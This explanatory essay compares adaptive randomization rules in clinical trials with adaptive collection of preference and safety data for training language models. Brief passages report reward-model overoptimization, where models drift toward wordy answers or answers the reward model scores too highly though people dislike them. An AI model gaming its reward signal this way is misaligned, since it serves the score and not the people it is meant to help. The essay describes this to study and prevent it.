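# What adaptive clinical trial controversies teach about adaptive data collection for alignment

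## Adaptive trials and adaptive data collection: the basic ideas

A clinical trial is an experiment that compares medical treatments by giving them to different groups of patients. Most trials fix each patient's chance of receiving each treatment before enrolment begins. In a few, the chances change as results come in, and more of the later patients receive the treatments that have done well. Statisticians call this response-adaptive randomization. The idea dates from 1933 and became notorious in the 1980s through trials of ECMO, a form of heart-lung bypass, in newborns.

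Companies that build AI language models also use early results to decide what data to collect next. They ask people which of two answers is better, and a program may pick the next pair based on the judgements so far. Testers who look for unsafe behaviour tend to search where they have already found some. *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best, is very popular in machine learning, while adaptive randomization remains rare in medicine. In 2020 the statistician Peter Thall advised anyone offered it to "Just Say No". Whether the medical objections should worry AI developers depends on what each side is trying to learn from its data.

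### Why trials randomize

Each treatment being compared in a trial is called an arm. One arm is usually a control, such as standard care. The outcome is what the investigators measure in each patient to judge the treatment, for instance survival after a month. Under equal randomization, each patient has the same chance of entering each arm, which is one half with two arms and one third with three.

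A. Bradford Hill designed the first randomized clinical trial, which tested streptomycin as a treatment for tuberculosis in 1946. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) explains why trials assign treatments at random. If doctors simply alternated between the old drug and the new one, a doctor who knew that the new drug was next could hold the place for a patient who seemed suited to it, and the sicker patients might collect in the other group. Random assignment that the doctor cannot foresee prevents this. It also tends to balance the groups on everything else that affects recovery, including traits that nobody has thought to measure. Chance can still leave the groups somewhat unequal, but the analysis can allow for that because the investigators know the probabilities with which they assigned the treatments. They can even base the whole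 analysis on the random assignment. A randomization test holds the outcomes fixed, reruns the assignment many times, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one.

The more usual analysis compares the gap with its expected random variation. For two arms and a yes-or-no outcome, a common test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_0}{\sqrt{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)/N_0 + \hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)/N_1}}$$

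where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the observed success rates on the new treatment and the control, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of patients in each arm. If the investigators declare the new treatment better whenever $Z$ exceeds 1.96, they will do so about 2.5% of the time when the treatments are in fact equally good. That is the false positive rate (statisticians say type I error), and trials meant to confirm that a drug works usually hold it to 2.5% or 5%.

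Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. If half of patients recover on the control and 70% on the new treatment, the test above has a power of about 84% with 100 patients in each arm, and about 55% with 50 in each. These calculations assume that the size of each arm does not depend on the outcomes. Adaptive randomization breaks that assumption, and it can also bias the estimates, so that their average over many repetitions of the trial would differ from the true value.

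### What adapts in an adaptive trial

Changing the odds of assignment is only one way to adapt a trial. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline that regulators and drug companies wrote together and the US Food and Drug Administration released for comment. It covers any trial whose protocol allows in advance for changes based on interim results, which are results seen before data collection ends. Investigators may stop early, enrol more patients than planned, restrict the trial to a subgroup, drop a treatment, or alter the odds of assignment. The definition excludes changes that they improvise during the trial.

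Early stopping and response-adaptive randomization are easy to run together, since both act on interim results. Stopping early changes how many patients enter the trial. The coin that assigns each of them stays the same. Response-adaptive randomization changes the coin. In the notation of Robertson and colleagues, who treat early stopping as a separate kind of adaptation, the probability that patient $i$ receives treatment $k$ is

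$$\pi_{k,i} = \Pr(\text{patient } i \text{ receives } k \mid \text{earlier assignments and outcomes})$$

and it must stay above zero for every arm. The formulas that turn earlier outcomes into this probability differ a good deal from one design to the next. The word "earlier outcomes" does real work here, because trials can also adjust the odds for other reasons. *Clinical Trial Simulation* (2026) sorts randomization methods by what the odds depend on: nothing about the patients, their traits at entry, the outcomes so far, or traits and outcomes together. A trial that tilts the coin to keep the average age equal across arms is adaptive in a sense, but it does not favour the treatment that is winning.

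Different adaptations also cause different problems. A trial that may stop early for success tends to exaggerate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when the data look extreme. According to the FDA draft, recalculating the number of patients from the interim effect can more than double the false positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change. Shifting the odds of assignment makes a trial vulnerable to time trends, which are changes in outcomes over time that the treatments did not cause. An objection to one of these designs therefore does not apply to the others, though a trial that combines them can have several of these problems at once.

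### How preference comparisons train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Neither stage does much to improve qualities such as tact or harmlessness, which are hard to capture in one correct answer. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. When a user asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

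Developers use many thousands of these preference comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. The link between scores and judgements is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time; if the difference is 3 instead of 1, this rises to about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

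Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer the scores from the judgements. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual verdict under the current scores. When A scores one point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The program adjusts the reward model to minimise the average penalty. This is logistic regression on differences.

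The reward model then stands in for the human judges. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the language model's starting version. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Liu and colleagues describe how, under strong enough optimization, a language model can produce wordy or repetitive answers that score well but that people dislike. Some developers train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and some replace the human judge with another AI model. In both variants, someone or something must still decide which answers to compare.

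That decision can be adaptive in two ways. A developer may use a selection rule, a formula that picks the next comparison according to what the reward model has yet to learn. Even without such a rule, the data depend on earlier results. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the influential method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 as a loop in which developers collect comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, refit the reward model, train the system on it, and start again. Each round of judgements therefore changes the system that people judge in the next round, whereas a drug such as streptomycin stays the same throughout its trial.

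### Safety data

Safety data come in two kinds, and the same prompt can serve as either. The first kind is training examples, such as a dangerous request with a harmless answer marked as the better one, or a trick that made the model misbehave, paired with the response it should have given. Many of these tricks come from red teaming, in which people or other models probe for unsafe behaviour.

The others are tests, in which a developer runs the finished model on a set of prompts, has a person or a program judge each response, and publishes the share that passed or failed. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic reported how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it needlessly refused innocent ones. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the second. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos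 Preview, 97.84% of responses to requests that broke the company's rules were harmless, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of that model's system card. That is roughly 22 failures per thousand such requests, but it doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, where few people make them.

### Training, choosing and reporting

A trial estimates the difference between treatments that stay the same throughout. A developer who collects data adaptively may want to train a model, choose between models, or report a rate. An adaptation that helps with one of these aims can ruin another.

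Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of questions about medicines and to no others. If 5% of users' questions are about medicines, its failure rate in use is 1%. If testers notice where the failures are and devote half of their tests to medicines, the failure rate in their data rises to 10%. Reporting that figure as the rate in use would overstate it tenfold, even though every test was sound. For training, this sample is probably better than a representative one, because it contains far more of the mistakes the developer wants to correct.

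The testers' mix of prompts can mislead a developer who is choosing between models. Suppose a rival model fails on 10% of medicine questions and nowhere else. It fails on 5% of the testers' mix, against 10% for the first model, and it is also safer in use, so the inflated figures do no harm. Suppose instead that the rival handles medicines perfectly and fails on 4% of everything else. It then looks five times safer on the testers' mix, with 2% failures against 10%, but in use it would fail nearly four times as often, 3.8% against 1%. Testing both models on identical prompts does not fix this problem. The mix of prompts has to resemble the use that the developer cares about, or the developer has to correct for the difference.

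Medical trials have a version of this problem even without adaptation. Random *assignment* supports a comparison between treatments, but estimating how a population fares on one treatment requires random *sampling* from that population, and trials enroll whoever is eligible, within reach and willing. *Treatment group-specific inferences in Phase III Randomized Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Passy and colleagues, 2025) found that 446 of 774 large cancer trials (58%) nonetheless reported a margin of error for a single arm's result, as if its patients had been randomly sampled. In one example, a trial of the lung cancer drug pembrolizumab gave an interval for median survival that began at 18.3 months, but the median among patients in ordinary Dutch practice was 15.8 months. A developer who wants to publish a failure rate therefore needs a kind of estimate that trials produce badly even when assignment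 probabilities are fixed, and the literature on adaptive randomization is unlikely to provide a complete solution.

Choosing between finished models is much closer to what a trial does, because the models don't change while they are being compared and the goal is to find out which is better. The FDA draft warns that whoever picks the treatment with the largest estimated effect will, on average, overestimate that effect, and this applies almost word for word to models. The overestimate is tolerable when a developer only needs to choose a model, but more of a problem when it advertises that model's score.

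Training has no real equivalent in a trial, because it produces a changed model and nobody has to publish an estimate. The reward model needs to give sensible scores to the answers that the language model will drift towards, which may be rare or absent in the data. It also matters whose preferences the scores represent. PRISM drew on 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Liu and colleagues ask whether a reward model should represent their average preferences, those of particular groups, or each person's separately. They consider it a largely open problem to measure uncertainty validly when data are collected adaptively and judges disagree.

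Some parts of a clinical trial correspond more closely to AI data collection than others. The patient fits worst, being both a unit of data and a person with something at stake. In AI work these roles are separate, since a prompt is a unit of data with no interests. A developer can also give the same prompt to two models, whereas a patient who has had one treatment can rarely start afresh on the other.

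| In a trial | Nearest counterpart in AI data collection | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The prompt, as a unit of data; annotators and later users, as people with interests | No good counterpart: nobody is both |
| Arm | A model, a type of prompt, or a pair of answers to compare | Good for finished models; poor during training, when the answers keep changing |
| Outcome, such as survival | A preference, or a verdict that a response was unsafe | Partial: these are judgements, and reasonable judges disagree |
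| Investigator | The developer's staff, or the program that selects the next comparison | Partial: a trial can reserve interim results for an independent committee, while developers usually see their own |
| Regulator, who reviews the evidence before a drug goes on sale | Outside evaluators and public authorities with some power over AI | No good counterpart: none reviews a preference dataset as drug regulators review a trial |

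## How response-adaptive trials decide who gets which treatment

A response-adaptive trial needs a rule that uses the outcomes so far to set the next patient's chance of getting each treatment. Statisticians have proposed many such rules since 1933. Given the same results, one rule can give two treatments equal chances while another makes one of them almost certain, partly because the rules have different aims. Some try to treat the trial's own patients well, while others try to measure the difference between treatments as precisely as possible. The simplest trials compare two treatments and count each outcome as a success or a failure.

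### Thompson's rule and how to slow it down

The oldest rule is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. It bases a patient's odds of receiving each treatment on the current probability that the treatment is the better one. Calculating that probability requires a starting assumption about how well the treatments might work, called a prior. The usual choice is the uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before the first patient. Each outcome then shifts belief towards the success rates that best explain the results.

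Suppose treatment A has succeeded in 3 of 4 patients and treatment B in 1 of 4. Write $r$ for the successes on a treatment, $s$ for the failures and $n$ for their total. Thompson's exact formula for the probability that A has the higher true success rate, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reproduces, is then

$$q = P(p_A > p_B \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{r_A} \binom{r_A+r_B-j}{r_B}\binom{s_A+s_B+1+j}{s_B}}{\binom{n_A+n_B+2}{n_B+1}}$$

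Here the sum has four terms, 40 + 60 + 70 + 56 = 226, and the denominator is 252. So $q$ is 0.897, and the ninth patient has about a 90% chance of receiving A.

Those lopsided odds rest on only eight patients. If the treatments were equally good, randomly splitting the same four successes and four failures into two groups of four would give A at least three of the successes 24% of the time. If A's lead is luck, the trial will be slow to reveal it because few patients now go to B.

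In 2007 Peter Thall, who later coined the "Just Say No" advice, and Kyle Wathen published a damped version. It raises the probabilities to a power $c$ before turning them into odds:

$$\pi_A = \frac{q^c}{q^c + (1-q)^c}$$

Setting $c$ to 1 gives Thompson's rule, and setting it to 0 gives equal randomization. With $c = 1/2$, the 90% in the example becomes about 75%. Thall and Wathen also suggested increasing $c$ during the trial, from almost 0 for the first patient to 1/2 for the last. If $q$ were 90%, the ninth patient in a trial of 200 would have a 51% chance of receiving A, and a patient halfway through would have a 63% chance.

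### Play-the-winner and the urn

In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), Robbins imagined a gambler who has two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for every head. One simple strategy is to keep tossing the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. Marvin Zelen proposed the same rule for clinical trials in 1969 and called it play-the-winner. The next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. If treatment A works in 90% of patients and treatment B in 70%, the average run is 10 patients on A and 3.3 on B, so about 75% of patients receive A in the long run.

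The rule uses only the latest outcome, so even after a hundred patients, a single failure sends the next patient to the other treatment, however good the first one's record. Robbins calculated that his gambler could lose up to 17 cents a toss compared with someone who knew the better coin, against up to 50 cents for picking a coin at random and sticking to it. He then described a strategy whose average loss approaches zero. The gambler tosses whichever coin has done better so far, except that each coin is also tossed at certain times, fixed in advance and increasingly rare, regardless of its record. Without those forced tosses, a good coin with an unlucky start might never be tossed again.

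Robbins stressed that the gambler has no final decision to make and need not estimate how far the coins differ. A technology company that uses Thompson sampling to allocate web traffic is in a similar position, because it can simply collect the revenue. But a trial must also establish which treatment doctors outside it should use. This difference matters for an argument in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that the case for adapting should be at least as strong in trials, where patients' health is at stake, as in web traffic, where only advertising revenue is.

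A more immediate problem with play-the-winner in a trial is that a doctor who knows the last outcome also knows the next treatment, so the rule is as open to manipulation as simple alternation. According to *Efficient Doubly Adaptive Biased Coin Designs for Multiple Treatments* (2026), deterministic assignment maximizes this selection bias.

In 1978 L. J. Wei and S. Durham therefore replaced the fixed switch with a draw from an imaginary urn. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* sets out the steps. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. The investigators draw a ball at random, give the patient that treatment and put the ball back. After a success they add another ball of the same kind, and after a failure a ball for the other treatment. The chance that patient $i$ receives A is the share of A balls:

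$$\pi_{A,i} = \frac{1 + \text{successes on A} + \text{failures on B}}{i+1}$$

The odds are already two to one for the second patient. After the eight patients in the earlier example, 7 of the urn's 10 balls are for A, so the ninth patient has a 70% chance of receiving it. In the long run, the urn rule assigns the same share of patients to each treatment as play-the-winner does. The 1985 trial of ECMO in newborns used the urn rule.

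### Rules that aim at a ratio

Urn rules are intuitive, but nobody derived them as the best way to achieve a stated goal. From about 2000, statisticians increasingly started from a goal, worked out how they would divide the patients to meet it if they already knew the true success rates, and then designed a rule to steer towards that division.

Robbins had given one answer in 1952. To estimate the difference between two averages as precisely as possible from a fixed number of observations, divide the observations in proportion to the standard deviations, so that the more variable group gets more. For success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the share for A is

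$$\rho_{\text{Neyman}} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}+\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Neyman allocation maximizes power for the usual test by assigning more patients to the treatment whose outcomes vary more. Yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the success rate is near 50%. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 70%, B's outcomes vary more, so only about 40% of patients receive A, the better treatment. Robertson and colleagues point out that Neyman allocation sends most patients to the worse treatment whenever the two success rates add up to more than 100%.

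William Rosenberger and colleagues looked for a kinder ratio in 2001. They minimized the expected number of failures,

$$(1-p_A)N_A + (1-p_B)N_B,$$

while holding the variance of the estimated difference, and with it the power, constant. The solution is the square-root rule:

$$\rho_{\text{square root}} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A}}{\sqrt{p_A}+\sqrt{p_B}}$$

The square-root rule always favours the better treatment, though in this example it assigns only about 53% of patients to A. Here, gaining information more efficiently means more treatment failures, but the differences are small. Suppose equal randomization needs 200 patients and leads to 40 failures. Neyman allocation reaches the same power with about 192 patients and 42 failures, while the square-root rule needs about 206 patients and prevents roughly a tenth of one failure. Both rules do better when treatments mostly fail. With success rates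 of 30% and 10%, either would assign at least 60% of patients to the better treatment and cut the expected failures from 160 to about 149 at the same power.

In a real trial the investigators don't know the success rates, so they estimate them as outcomes arrive and recalculate the target. A common way to steer assignments toward the target is the doubly adaptive biased coin, which Feifang Hu and Li-Xin Zhang put into its modern form in 2004. It sets the next patient's chance of receiving each treatment from both the current target and how patients have been divided so far. If A has fallen behind its target share, the next patient's chance of receiving A rises above that share. Later designs reduce how much the final division varies from one trial to the next, because this variation lowers statistical power.

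### Rules that look ahead

The formulas so far don't account for what researchers might learn from the next patient's outcome. A treatment that few patients have received may be worth trying partly because the result would improve later decisions. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts.

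The optimal way to assign treatments can be found by working backwards through every possible sequence of results, but the calculations soon become unmanageable. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula by which three treatments and 100 patients require about 1.1 billion calculations. In 1974 Gittins and Jones found a shortcut for trials with no fixed end, in which each later success counts slightly less than the one before. They calculated a single number, now called the Gittins index, from each treatment's own results, and proved that always giving the treatment with the highest index is optimal. For the same problem this takes 4,851 calculations, and adding treatments doesn't increase the number.

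The index includes a bonus for uncertainty. In Villar and colleagues' table, where each success counts for 1% less than the previous one, a treatment with 1 success in 2 patients has an index of 0.784, and one with 3 successes in 6 has 0.695. Both succeeded half the time, but there is more to learn about the less tested one. The bonus can even outweigh a lower success rate. A treatment with 1 success in 3 patients has an index of 0.673, higher than the 0.650 for one with 5 in 10. For outcomes on a continuous scale, *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* gives the index as the estimated average plus a multiple of its uncertainty.

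Real trials end, so there is less reason to experiment on later patients, when few remain to benefit. The Whittle index, a version for a fixed number of patients, accounts for this. With 80 patients remaining, the treatment with 1 success in 3 still has the higher index in the last comparison. With 40 remaining, its index is slightly lower, at 0.6067 against 0.6075. For the final patient, the bonus disappears and only the estimated success rates count.

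Villar and colleagues noted that nobody had used any of this theory in an actual trial. They quoted the statistician Peter Armitage, who suggested in 1985 that the theoreticians might have "got hold of the wrong problem" and that the practitioners might be at fault too. One obstacle is that the index, like play-the-winner, assigns treatments without randomizing. In 2015 Villar, Wason and Bowden published a randomized version, the forward-looking Gittins index. For each small block of patients, it calculates how often the index would choose each treatment across the block's possible outcomes, then randomizes patients with those probabilities.

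This rule aggressively favors the treatment that is doing better. If A has succeeded in 3 of 4 patients and B in 1 of 4, A would have to fail in four more patients in a row before its index fell below B's. With the same record and patients assigned in blocks of five, each patient would have about a 99% chance of receiving A. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-Arm Clinical Trials* (Villar and Rosenberger, 2017) extended the method to patients with different traits by treating each pairing of a treatment and a type of patient as a separate arm.

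### Burn-in and limits on the odds

Every rule is least reliable for the first few patients. Neyman allocation can fail outright. If A succeeds in each of its first three patients, its estimated variability is zero, so its target share is too. The standard remedy is a burn-in, an opening period of equal randomization. A 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine used the urn rule but began with a burn-in to keep the groups from becoming too unequal.

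Choosing the length of the burn-in is harder. As Robbins noted in 1952, a short first stage gives poor estimates, while a long one leaves too few observations to make use of good ones. Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *A burn-in(g) question*, studied this problem for Thompson's rule with two treatments, using exact calculation instead of simulation. They set the test's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate when both treatments worked half the time. In a trial of 60 patients without burn-in, the rate rose to 14.5% when both worked more than 90% of the time. When treatments are that good, whichever one gets ahead keeps producing successes, so the rule rarely assigns patients to the other. More frequent failures would shift patients back towards the neglected treatment.

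A burn-in covering half the trial, with a quarter of all patients on each treatment, reduced the worst false positive rate to about 6.4% with 60 patients and 6.3% with 240. Tang and colleagues suggest this length as a rule of thumb for exploratory trials. For trials where regulators demand strict control of false positives, they recommend exact tests, which account for the adaptive rule and keep the rate at or below 5% whatever the burn-in length. This advice is sensible because the ordinary test's rate still exceeded 5% after a burn-in of half the trial, which also left only the other half for adapting. A very short burn-in can also help patients. With 60 patients and a ten-point difference in success rates, the better treatment received its largest share of patients, on average, when the burn-in was one patient per treatment.

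Investigators can also set minimum and maximum allocation probabilities. ARREST, a trial of ECMO for adults in cardiac arrest, used Thompson's rule but kept each patient's chance of either treatment between 25% and 75%. It randomized patients in groups of 30, starting with an equal split. The trial stopped after the first group because the probability that ECMO was superior, 0.9861, exceeded the threshold of 0.986, so it never used the adaptive probabilities.

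A floor, like Robbins's forced tosses, keeps evidence coming in about the treatment that is behind. But it also means some patients must keep receiving a treatment that looks worse, even after the evidence has become strong. For trials with several new treatments, Villar and colleagues proposed randomizing patients to the control at a fixed rate and adapting only among the new treatments. Each new treatment has to be compared with the control, so a shortage of control patients would weaken every comparison.

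### Which criticisms apply to which rule

The table shows A's share under each rule for the example record and for a record ten times as large. For the Neyman and square-root rules, this is the target share. The table omits play-the-winner because that rule depends only on the latest outcome.

| Rule | A has 3 of 4, B has 1 of 4 | A has 30 of 40, B has 10 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 50% |
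| Urn | 70% | 74% |
| Thompson sampling | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Thompson, damped with exponent 1/2 | 75% | over 99% |
| Thompson, limited to 25–75% | 75% | 75% |
| Neyman allocation | 50% | 50% |
| Square-root rule | 63% | 63% |
| Gittins index | 100% | 100% |

Under Thompson's rule, the odds of assigning A depend on the strength of the evidence, so they keep growing as the same success rates persist, and damping only delays this. Under the urn, the odds depend on the success rates and soon level off. Neyman allocation does not favour A here, because outcomes are equally variable at success rates of 75% and 25%.

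Robertson and colleagues argue that the rules differ so much that many critics of adaptive randomization are criticizing only one kind. Opponents still cite the 1985 ECMO trial, but it is evidence about the urn rule in a very small trial. Several influential papers warn that adaptive randomization reduces power or may assign most patients to the worse treatment, but their simulations covered only Thompson's rule and its damped versions. Equal randomization does not always maximize power either, since Neyman allocation can achieve higher power.

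Some objections apply to nearly every rule. If patients take a year to recover, most of a trial may be over before there are outcomes to adapt to. Most rules also reduce each treatment to one figure, such as an average or a success rate. *A General Theory of Nonparametric Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2026) warns that this can hide important differences between treatments. A treatment with a better average may still give more patients a very bad result if its effects vary more.

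*A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* (2026) covers 2015 to 2024 and identifies only 19 trials that used these methods to put more patients on the better treatment. It focuses on practical difficulties that the simple formulas leave out, including missing data and repeated measurements of the same patient. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) reviewed a broader set of 65 trials in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*. Robertson and colleagues note in a 2026 editorial that 71% of those 65 trials lacked clear details of how investigators implemented the statistics. Without such details, readers may be unable to tell which criticisms apply to a given trial.

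## How preference and safety data for AI models are collected adaptively

The only decision about each new patient in an adaptive trial is which treatment to assign. Collecting preference comparisons involves more decisions, including which prompt to use, which models answer it, which two answers to compare and who judges them. Any of these can depend on earlier results. Developers adapt mainly by collecting new comparisons with each new version of a model. Some also use a selection rule to pick individual comparisons, and safety testers concentrate on weaknesses they have already found.

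### Repeated rounds

The simplest loop needs no selection rule, because earlier judgements have already shaped the model that writes the answers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of adaptive data collection at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new language model on all of them, and gave the new language model to the crowdworkers.

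The purpose was to fix a weakness in the reward model, which was least reliable for high-scoring answers because it had been trained on few of them. A language model trained to score well produces many such answers, and comparing them supplies the missing data. The judgements also get harder to predict as the answers improve. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of judgements on answers from the original language model, but only 67% on answers from the weekly versions.

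Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives, so the next round of this loop may compare answers that are much alike. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by deploying several versions of the model to crowdworkers at once. The data also adapted within each conversation, because the answer a crowdworker picked became part of the conversation and shaped the next prompt.

Meta ran a similar loop on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches. People wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons from the latest version, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of answers. The third version learned only from answers that the second had written and became worse at rhyming, so later versions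 also learned from the best answers of all their predecessors. For the image-related comparisons described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made weekly changes to the pool of models that supplied answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such a loop in a commercial product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to increase how much people used the product rather than to make the model safe, but the steps are much the same.

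Each round starts with conversations between users and the current version. Software removes private or unsafe material, thins out very similar prompts, and applies quotas, such as a 3% limit on the share of conversations from any single character. Trained annotators then compare answers, and Meta retrains the reward model and the chat model.

For the reinforcement learning stage, Meta favours prompts where the current model's answers get low scores, or where several answers to the same prompt get very different scores. The second criterion proved more dependable. Nie and colleagues found that a low average often reflected the style or length of a conversation instead of its difficulty, because reward scores are only relative. A wide spread means the model can already produce both good and bad answers, so training has good answers to reinforce.

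The reward model has to be retrained often. A model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of the verdicts in September's batch of recorded conversations but only 57.2% in October's. Guessing would get 50%. Retraining with the October data raised the October figure to 72.1%.

Version 12 failed for a related reason. Its answers to users' prompts beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time by the reward model's scores, well above the usual 50–65%. But on prompts from Meta's internal testing it won only 43.7% of the time, and in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim to keep the reward model's estimated win rate below 65%.

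### Why close calls are informative

Repeating the collection changes which answers are available, and a separate selection rule determines which of them to compare. The rule uses the reward model's current scores to pick the comparisons that seem most useful from a pool of possible ones. After people judge these comparisons, the developer retrains the reward model and applies the rule again.

One way to define "useful" comes straight from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $d$ be the difference between the scores of answers A and B, and $p$ the probability that A wins. The information that one verdict provides about $d$ is

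$$I = p(1-p)$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Estimating $d$ to a given precision therefore takes nearly three times as many comparisons at 90% as at 50%, and 25 times as many at 99%. It takes many verdicts to tell whether A wins 98% or 99.5% of the time, even though those rates correspond to score gaps of 3.9 and 5.3.

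A close call isn't always worth judging, though. Two identical answers have a 50% chance each, and comparing them would teach the reward model nothing. The fuller formula in Liu and colleagues accounts for this. A reward model typically turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two answers' features, the information about the weights is

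$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

The last part, $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$, is a table of numbers that grow in size as the answers become less alike. The most informative comparisons are therefore between answers that differ a lot but are about equally good, such as a blunt answer with all the facts and a tactful one that omits a few.

D-optimal design extends this from single comparisons to whole batches. It adds up the information from every comparison in a batch and chooses the batch whose total has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. This keeps a batch from measuring one feature very well while ignoring another. Suppose that only accuracy and tact matter, and that the answers in each comparison differ by one unit in just one of these features. If nothing is known yet, every $p$ is 0.5 and each comparison adds 0.25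 to the information about its feature. The determinant is the information about accuracy multiplied by the information about tact. Using all ten comparisons on accuracy gives 2.5 × 0 = 0, a nine-to-one split gives about 0.56, and an even split gives 1.56.

As with Neyman allocation in a trial, the best design depends on unknown probabilities, so the program has to use current estimates of them. Liu and colleagues add that these methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate those approximations are for deep networks.

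Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard designs still waste judgements. Suppose the score difference is between 1 and 5 for one pair of answers, and between −0.3 and 0.5 for another. A rule that targets the widest uncertainty would pick the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's method would pick the second, because it weighs the uncertainty about each difference against the size of the difference and so gives priority to near-ties.

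They judge success by whether the reward model identifies the right winner in every pair. That is reasonable for ranking answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, so it may matter whether the winner's score is higher by 1 or by 5.

Human verdicts add a further complication because they can be harder to predict when the two answers seem similar. In *Llama 2*, the safety reward model predicted about 94% of verdicts in its own test set when people thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55% when they saw hardly any difference. Anthropic's researchers discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed the weakest level of preference, including many of those that the formula ranks highest.

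Both positions can make sense because the formula assumes that verdicts follow the scores to a known degree, but some judges are careless or inexpert, and their verdicts barely track quality. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each judge a reliability $\beta$ and multiply the score difference by it before calculating $p$. The information about the difference then becomes $\beta^2 p(1-p)$. For a difference of one point, a judge with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time and provides 0.197 units of information. A judge with a reliability of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, so the comparison looks closer, but it provides only 0.010 units. To address this, Liu and colleagues also describe a method that uses D-optimal design to choose both the judge and the comparison. Many methods for choosing judges assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject, but a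 nurse, for example, is probably less reliable on computer code than on medicine.

### Disagreement and duels

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people will prefer one answer to another because people are evenly divided, or because it was trained on too few similar answers. More judgements would help only in the second case. Training several reward models can help distinguish the two cases. If five models all predict 50%, another judgement is unlikely to change much. If they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but another judgement would help show which are wrong.

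In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out that Christiano's team found this made results worse on some tasks. Cercola and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, by measuring how sharply its errors increase when its weights move away from their best values. If the errors hardly increase, many other weights fit the data almost as well, so the uncertainty is high. To keep the calculation manageable, they do this only for the final layer, which has about 512 weights.

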